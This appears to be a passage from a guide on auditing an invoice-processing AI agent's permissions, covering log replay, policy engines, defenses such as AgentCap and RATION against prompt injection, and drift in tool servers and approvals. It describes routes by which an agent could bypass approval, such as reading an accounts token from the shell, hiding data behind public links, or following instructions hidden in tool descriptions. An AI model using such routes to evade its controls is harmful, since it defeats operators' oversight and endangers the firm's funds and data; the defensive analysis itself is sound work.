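The firm needs to judge both the severity and the reversibility of an action. Severity shows how carefully someone should consider the action, and reversibility helps decide whether they must do so before it happens. Both depend on the deployment. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file after a colleague had edited it erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. Version history on the invoice archive makes recovery possible, but whoever restores an invoice still has to check for later changes.

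### Changing the default and replaying the log

The invoice firm wants to change its default from "allow" to "ask", and a replay can estimate how many approval requests this would add. Suppose its log of 2,000 runs contains 450 calls to the four unlisted tools:

| Call | Number | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Save a file in the invoice archive | 380 | Allow |
| Share a file by link with staff | 50 | Allow |
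| Save a file anywhere else | 19 | None; the default asks |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 1 | Ask |
| Create a forwarding rule | 0 | None; capability removed |

If the firm changes only the default, the clerk receives 450 additional approval requests, or one every four or five runs. One of them is the fraudulent change of bank details. If the firm first allows the two harmless kinds of call, only 20 of these requests remain, or one every 100 runs. The clerk is more likely to notice the fraud among 20 requests than among 450.

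Before enforcing the policy, the auditor should look at the 19 files that the agent saved elsewhere. If the work requires another folder, the firm can add it to the rule. If the agent had no reason to use those folders, the policy should require a request before it saves there.

Cloud providers have similar tools for testing changes to access rights. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes one that evaluates the past 90 days of access attempts twice, under the current policy and under the proposed one. Comparing the two replays isolates the effect of the proposed change, since the current policy may differ from the one in force when the attempts were made. The simulator also reports attempts it could not evaluate, for example because a rule has an unsupported condition. An auditor who writes a replay program should do the same, because counting these cases as unchanged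 would make the new policy look safer to introduce than it is.

A replay assumes that the agent would have made the same calls under the new policy. This is reasonable for a request that the clerk approves, since the agent then carries on as before. After a refusal, the agent might try the shell or give up, and the rest of the run would be different. A replay is therefore better at estimating how often a policy interrupts people than at predicting what happens after a refusal. It also shows little about whether the policy stops the actions it should, because the invoice log contains only one fraud. The auditor can test this by sending the host prepared requests for those actions.

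### Rules for the three hidden effects

The new default does not reach the three hidden effects, so the firm has to deal with them one by one.

The accounts token can no longer add payees, but the agent can still read its file from the shell. The agent could use the token to change bank details directly, bypassing the new approval rule for that tool. The firm should run the accounts server under a separate account and keep the token where the shell cannot read it.

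A firewall rule can limit which internet addresses the shell contacts. The firewall's log lists the addresses the agent has used, and the firm can continue to allow those the work requires.

The firm can stop the agent from making files public by forbidding any call to the file-reading tool that uses the optional argument. In Cedar, a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule, so the general permission to read files can stay. In policy engines that apply the first matching rule, the new rule has to come before the old one. The host's log records arguments, so the firm can replay past calls and count how many the new rule would have refused.

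The firm now has a decision for all seven effects. The classes below apply Waghmare and Sufi's criteria to the example:

| Effect | Likely class | Decision | Where the firm enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | R1 until a payment uses the new number | Ask | Policy; token out of the shell's reach |
| Create a forwarding rule | R4 if mail goes to an outsider | Remove | Email token's permissions |
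| Save a file | R1 in the archive, with version history | Allow in the archive, otherwise ask | Policy and default |
| Share a file by link with staff | R3 | Allow | Policy |
| Add a payee | R1 until a payment goes to the payee | Remove | Accounts token's permissions |
| Send data to an internet address | R4 | Deny except for listed addresses | Firewall |
| Make a file public | R4 | Deny | Policy rule on the argument |

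The inventory also recorded the shell's route to deleting shared files as unknown. The firm can block this route by making the shared storage read-only for the shell's account.

### Checking whether the rules work together

Rules that are sensible on their own can still allow a dangerous combination or prevent the agent from doing its job. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks for both problems before a policy takes effect. The system also enforces the policy during a run. For each approved call, it issues a digital token that is valid for a short time and a limited number of uses.

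A rule in AgentCap names an action and the purposes the agent may use it for. It can also list prerequisites, which are capabilities the agent must already hold, and groups of capabilities the agent may not hold at the same time. In the AgentCap banking policy, the agent must have access to the account balance before it can send money. The token it then receives for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one transfer.

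A rule can also protect an argument, such as a payment's recipient. AgentCap then rejects a value that comes only from untrusted text, such as a document the agent has read, but accepts one that also appears in the user's request or another trusted source. At the invoice firm, this would block a new account number that appears only in an email, even a genuine supplier's, until somebody confirmed it through a trusted source.

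AgentCap's analyser checks whether the agent could hold each pair of capabilities at once. It reports pairs that combine access to sensitive data with a way to send data out. The operator also declares the capabilities each legitimate task needs, and the analyser checks whether the agent can acquire all of them together.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried the analyser on a customer-service policy with eight capabilities. It classified all 28 pairs, found six prohibited pairs, and found no dangerous combination of data access and outside communication. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer, because a prerequisite conflicted with a rule about which capabilities the agent could hold together. After they corrected a similar mistake in their banking policy, the analyser classified all 55 pairs among the policy's 11 capabilities, found nine prohibited pairs, and confirmed that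 the agent could complete all six declared tasks.

The invoice agent's 15 effects form 105 pairs. An analyser of this kind should flag the pair that combines looking up a supplier with sending a message, because the agent could use it to send bank details to an outsider. Prohibiting the pair would also stop the agent from answering suppliers' questions about their own records, so the firm can reasonably allow both effects and rely on the approval rule for outgoing mail. The new ban on public file links makes that approval more useful, since the agent can no longer hide the bank details behind such a link.

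The analyser examines only the capabilities in the policy, so it would not have found the payee permission behind the accounts token. It can supplement an inventory but not replace one. Its results come from two small policies that the researchers wrote themselves.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested enforcement more widely. In AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, AgentCap reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from 45.6% to 5.1%, and on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to zero. When there was no attack, it reduced task completion by 3.1 percentage points for GPT-4o and 7.2 for GPT-5.4. On a second benchmark, InjecAgent, the reductions were 11.7 and 5.9 points. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks and did not change them after testing began, but a firm rarely has such a complete description of what its agent will have to do.

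Some of the remaining attacks used arguments that the policy did not protect, or text from fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. Like unclassified capabilities, these are gaps in the policy. Rules can also be too narrow. In Progent, a language model writes the policy for each task, and these policies often allowed only the argument values the model had predicted. With GPT-4o, agents completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks under Progent and 78.4% under AgentCap.

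### Enforcing the policy in stages

A replay covers only past calls, so the firm should also try the new rules on current ones before enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how its policy engine for agents can evaluate a rule on every request and record the result without acting on it. The engine also counts how often the rule would have changed the decision. If that count stays at zero for a representative period, enforcing the rule should not block current work. The operator can then activate the rule, and return it to "log only" mode if problems appear.

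The engine tests each logged rule together with the active rules but not with the other logged rules. Suppose one logged rule permits a call and another forbids it. The log may show that the first rule would allow the call, but the call will fail once both rules are active. The firm should therefore also replay all the new rules together.

AWS has a second "log only" setting for the whole engine, which overrides the settings of individual rules. A rule marked "active" blocks nothing while the engine is in this mode, so an auditor has to check both settings. The engine-wide mode is useful when an operator first connects an agent, because AWS blocks every tool call through its gateway until a rule allows it.

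The firm should enforce some rules immediately instead of testing them in "log only" mode first, because a rule in that mode provides no protection. The approval rule for bank details is one of these, since it would have interrupted one run in 2,000, and that run was the fraud. It makes more sense to start the firewall's list of addresses in "log only" mode, because a missing address could stop ordinary work. The firm can enforce the new default once the rules for common harmless calls are active.

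### Learning a policy from logs

An operator can also have a program write the policy from records of past activity. SELinux, a security system for Linux, has offered a version of this for years. Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* explains that in permissive mode, SELinux allows actions that its policy would refuse and logs them as denials. An administrator can apply this mode to a single program while the rest of the computer stays protected. The audit2allow tool then turns the denials into rules that allow the same actions.

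Red Hat advises against generating a rule with audit2allow as the first response to a denial, because the cause is often a wrong label on a file. In one of its examples, a diagnostic program assigns a confidence score of 92.2 to a wrong label as the cause and 1.41 to a missing permission. The generated rules can also be broad. In another example, a program tries to write to one folder, and the resulting rule lets it write to every folder with the same label.

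Cloud providers apply the same idea to accounts. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a tool that drafts a policy from an account's recent activity. For some services, the tool can determine only that the account used the service, so a person has to add the permitted actions. A Google Cloud tool examines 90 days of use and recommends removing excess access. Google's example is a user whose role includes more than 2,000 permissions because the administrator did not know which ones she needed.

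*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to AI agents. It sorts past requests into categories of similar tasks. For each category, it identifies which tools the agent used and limits the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processes. By default, each limit is the 95th percentile of past runs, so about one ordinary run in 20 exceeds it.

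When a request arrives, a language model assigns it to a category and extracts any limits the user has stated, such as a recipient or a maximum payment. RATION blocks calls that break those stated limits or use a tool outside the learned list. If a call would exceed a learned numerical limit, RATION holds it and tells the agent to reconsider. It then raises that limit by half, so the agent can continue if it still considers the call necessary.

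On DTap, the hardest of four benchmarks, RATION reduced successful attacks from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more tasks under attack (69.1%, up from 65.7%). On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded with RATION. Most of the protection came from limits that users had stated. In DTap's telecom tasks, these limits reduced successful attacks from 42.3% to 14.7%. Adding the learned tool list reduced this to 6.4%, and adding the learned numerical limits did not reduce it further. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the numerical limits reduced successful attacks from 5.9% to 1.4%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 63.6% to 57.3%.

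RATION has a permissive default of its own. If a request fits no category, the agent may use every available tool, with the highest limits from any category. An unusual request therefore gets the loosest learned policy. An operator could have the system ask a person instead.

### Use is not the same as need

A log records what the agent used, not what it needed, so a policy learned from it can block legitimate work. For example, a policy learned from the invoice agent's log between February and November might stop it from closing the accounts in December. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), which presents a general method for deriving access policies from data, includes tests with logs that cover only about 7% of all possible requests. It concludes that an administrator has to review the resulting policy and decide about the requests that the log does not represent well.

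Logs also contain actions that nobody should have allowed. The invoice log includes the fraudulent change of bank details, and a program that treated every logged call as legitimate would add the tool used for that change to the allowed list. Agents make this problem worse because, as Yang and colleagues found, they often choose broader tools than a task requires. Red Hat notes that ordinary programs also probe for more access than they need.

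*Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) describes a method that scores each candidate rule and omits those with low scores. It reports a permission as a possible mistake if only the omitted rules would have granted it. The paper also recommends considering how often people use a permission. But frequency alone cannot distinguish a wrong action from legitimate work that comes up once a year.

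Operators can fill some of the gaps without waiting for another year of logs. According to AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity*, many customers run a set list of tasks from test accounts with broad access to see what those tasks require. The invoice firm could run the December procedures in a test environment. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes using machine learning to predict which unused permissions somebody is likely to need. For unpredictable needs, Google Cloud's *Review and apply role recommendations for projects, folders, and organizations* suggests replacing permanent access with temporary access on request. An "ask" default works similarly for an agent.

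These methods help with missing permissions but do little about excessive ones. A test account with broad access may use a broader tool than necessary, just as the agent does. *VEPA* (2026) has a language model propose rules based on records of an agent's actions, but a rule takes effect only after passing a fixed check and a replay. The replay tests whether an update fixes a new failure without breaking cases the policy already handled correctly. But if the records list the fraudulent change as an ordinary success, the replay will treat allowing it as correct.

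A person therefore has to review the learned policy, and *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion. The reviewer's time is best spent on what the policy allows, because an "ask" default will reveal permissions the program wrongly left out but not those it wrongly included.

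## How long an audit stays valid

An audit describes an agent's capabilities on one day, and any later change in them is called drift. Suppose the invoice firm starts enforcing its new policy in March. In May, the company that hosts the files server adds an optional argument to the tool for saving files. The argument makes the server also send a copy of the file to any web address the model supplies. The firm's rule allows the tool whenever the folder is "invoice-archive" and doesn't check the new argument. The copy is sent from the hosting company's machine, so it never passes through the firm's firewall. The agent can now send invoices to outsiders without approval, although nobody at the firm has changed anything.

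### Where drift comes from

| Change | Example at the invoice firm | What goes out of date in the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| A server changes its tools | The accounts server adds refunds | Effects, routes and the evidence from tool lists and code |
| A credential gains rights | The accounts provider lets existing tokens export all records | Effects and routes that use the credential |
| The host remembers an approval | The clerk clicks "always allow" for outgoing mail | Policy status |
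| The agent saves a note or skill | A note tells it to copy invoices to an outside address | Routes, especially combinations of tools |
| The operator replaces the model | The new model can attack the accounts database | Notes on competence, and test results |
| The surroundings change | Another department's program starts acting on files in a shared folder | Effects and routes outside the declared tools |

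Remembered approvals and new models do not change the agent's reach, but they still make parts of the inventory wrong.

An agent's credentials can gain rights without anyone changing the agent. For example, an agent that runs under a clerk's login gains new rights when the clerk is promoted. Ending access when the task ends limits this problem, but many firms don't do this. In a survey by the security vendor Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders said they had no automatic way to remove an AI tool's access when a session ended (Help Net Security, *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, 2026). In a survey by another vendor, 1Password, 40% of developers gave agents access that lasts longer than the task (Help Net Security, *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 2026).

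*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the published versions of 515 servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. Added tools and reworded descriptions were among the most common changes. The servers' histories differ in length, so the 54.6% is not a monthly rate.

### Approvals that outlast the tool they were for

When a user chooses "always allow", the approval also covers any later changes to the tool, unless the host checks for them. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example from Desktop Commander, a tool server. In version 0.1.34, its command-running tool accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an argument for choosing the shell that interprets the command. A rule written for one shell's syntax may not recognise a dangerous command written for another shell.

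Ameur and colleagues looked at eight hosts, software libraries and scanners, and found none that requests a new approval specifically because a tool has started to accept more inputs. VS Code, for instance, keeps an approval as long as the tool's identifier stays the same. They could not settle the question for two of the eight.

The study then compared successive releases of 39 public servers. In 580 cases, a tool's input format changed but every old call still worked, so a developer would call the update compatible. In 412 of these, the tool accepted input it had previously rejected. Many of these additions were harmless, but at least 76 affected an argument that determines what the tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs. Most of the 76 came from six servers, so the study shows that such changes happen, but not how common they are.

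The firm should store each approval with a copy of the tool definition it covers. When the definition changes, the approval should lapse until somebody has read the new definition.

### What 89 days of the registry looked like

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) measured how quickly entries in the official MCP registry change. Each entry gives a server's name, its version, a description of at most 100 characters, and where to download or contact the server. Bharti used 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, while the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 active servers.

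Bharti had enough snapshots to compare entries for 18,748 servers, and 75.2% of those entries never changed. The most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes, which makes a daily rate misleading. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. If those changes had fallen on entries at random, 73% of entries would have changed at least once in 89 days. Among the servers Bharti could follow for that long, only about 19% had a change, because the same entries kept changing.

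Bharti tested whether an auditor with limited time could recheck only the servers that change most. The test ranked servers by their changes in the first 44 or 60 days, selected the top 5%, and counted how many of the servers that changed afterwards were in that group.

| What changed | Share caught, of servers already listed | Share caught, of all servers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Any part of the entry | 26–29% | 13–17% |
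| The description | 19–22% | 9–12% |

The selection does much better than chance, which would catch 5% of the servers already listed, but it still misses most changes. Around half the servers that changed had joined the registry after the ranking, so no ranking by history could have included them. There is also very little history for descriptions, since only 5% of servers had changed theirs in the first 44 days, and the rest were in arbitrary order.

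Bharti recommends rechecking a server whenever the hash of its description changes. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and in practice any edit to the text changes it. Across the whole registry, this would have required about 39 rechecks a day in the last month of the study. Bharti also recommends checking every entry periodically, which would take about 2,700 checks a day if done weekly or 630 if done monthly. Bharti runs a commercial scanner of such descriptions, but the data behind the recommendation are public.

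Sweeps also take more work as the registry grows. Afsar counted 16,548 servers on 14 July and 24,135 on 22 August. The share of servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% over the same period. Two counts are too few to establish a trend, but the difference between local and remote servers matters for drift because a firm decides when to update a server on its own machine, while the operator of a remote server can change it at any time.

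A firm with three servers can check them all without a ranking, but it can still use the fact that Bharti also found new servers change most. In a group that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. It therefore makes sense to check a server more often when it first appears in the registry.

### From registry entries to one agent

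The invoice agent has three tool servers. Suppose each has a 25% chance of changing its registry entry within 89 days, independently of the others. The chance that none changes is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, so the chance that at least one changes is 58%.

The 19% that Bharti measured by following servers for the full period gives a 47% chance that at least one of the three servers changes. For descriptions alone, the single-server figure is just under 7%, which gives 19% for three. These calculations assume that the servers change independently, which is also doubtful. If one publisher runs all three and updates them together, the chance that at least one changes is closer to the chance for a single server.

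These percentages don't measure the chance that the agent's capabilities changed. A new version may only correct a spelling mistake. A server can also gain a tool while its registry entry stays the same, because the registry does not record tool definitions, as Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server*. Kraishan compared 8,900 servers that had published more than one version and found that 4.2% had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but a user's host gives no warning of them, and a takeover by an attacker would look the same.

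The firm should therefore hash the full tool definitions that its own servers return, including the input formats. This would have revealed the new argument on the files server. It would not reveal a change in the code behind an unchanged definition, and keeping the same version number doesn't guarantee unchanged behaviour either. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools gave different responses, although every server's version number stayed the same.

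Those seven changes look harmless. Three were in weather tools, whose answers are supposed to vary, and one was in a tool that recommends documentation. The other three were differently worded error messages after a reinstall, which brought in the current version of a supporting library. But a harmful change could arrive in the same way. Repeating saved requests can detect some of these changes if the requests trigger the altered behaviour, but it cannot detect a tool that returns the right answer and secretly sends a copy elsewhere.

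### Calendar, content or event

| What starts a recheck | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| A date in the calendar | Fixed and easy to plan, but mostly spent on things that have not changed | Everything that happens between two dates |
| A change in content, such as a new hash | Cheap to detect; somebody has to read each change | Code, data and rights that the hash does not cover |
| An event, such as a new model or a clerk's promotion | Low, if people report events | Changes that nobody reports or that happen at another company |

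Of these, only scheduled checks eventually catch changes that have no visible sign. With quarterly checks, a change made at a random time goes unnoticed for about 45 days on average and up to 90.

How often a content check requires a new approval depends on what it counts as a change. Ameur and colleagues calculated how many new approvals of existing tools different rules would require across 565 pairs of successive releases. A rule triggered by any change to a tool's definition, including its wording, would require 2,004. A rule triggered only by changes to the input format would require 1,197. Their own rule, triggered only when the tool might accept something new, would require 645. A rule triggered only when old calls stop working would require 617, but would miss all 412 of the compatible updates that widened a tool.

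Asking after any change is practical for a firm with 11 tools from servers. It is also safer than asking only after certain changes, because the model reads the tool descriptions and can follow instructions hidden in them. A firm with thousands of tools may need the narrower rule.

The reviewer should compare each new definition with the last audited one, not with the previous release. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that become malicious through a series of small changes, none of which would raise an alarm on its own.

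Event checks work only if somebody connects the event with the agent. The personnel department knows about the clerk's promotion but probably not that an agent uses the clerk's login. It is more reliable to have the identity system notify the agent's owner whenever the account's rights change. The firm should also keep dated copies of old policies, because a log may record a call without the version of the policy that allowed it, as Shi and DiFranzo (2026) note in *When Agents Act Unwatched*.

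### Agents that nobody runs

Drift continues while an agent is idle, because its servers and credentials can still change. Arrakis Security, a vendor, examined thousands of its customers' agents over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Some of them run only once a quarter, which could explain a 60-day gap but not a 180-day one. The vendor sells protection against this problem, and its customers may not be typical.

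About a quarter of the dormant agents could still be started from outside the organisation, through a web address that did not verify callers. A dormant agent produces no logs to review, and its owner may have left. The simplest remedy is to suspend a dormant agent's credentials automatically and audit the agent before restoring them. An agent with a known quarterly job can be allowed a longer idle period before suspension.

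### A schedule for the invoice agent

The firm can combine all three kinds of check. The intervals below are a judgement based on how much harm the agent could do. An agent that only reads public web pages would need far fewer checks.

| When | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Every day, by a script | Compare tool definitions, server addresses, credential permissions, saved skills and the policy file with the audited copies |
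| Before a planned change | Audit the affected entries before anyone connects a server, updates a local one, replaces the model or changes the rights of the agent's account |
| Every month | Repeat saved requests to the servers, look for new action types in the log, and review saved notes and "always allow" approvals |
| Every three months | Recheck shared folders, firewall rules, background programs and browser sessions, and repeat the active tests for payments and bank details |
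| Every November, before the annual accounts | Build a new inventory from scratch and compare it with the old one |
| After 60 days without a run | Suspend the agent's credentials |

If the daily script finds a changed tool, the host should treat that tool as unlisted until somebody has reviewed it. The firm's default is now "ask", so the agent can keep working while the clerk approves each call. In the May example, the clerk would have started receiving requests the next morning to save ordinary invoices, and the rule's owner would have found the new argument by comparing two short texts.

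Saved notes are on the monthly list because an agent may write some on every run, and people would soon ignore a script that alerted them every day. Whoever builds the November inventory should not read the old one first, because they would tend to look in the same places and miss the same routes.
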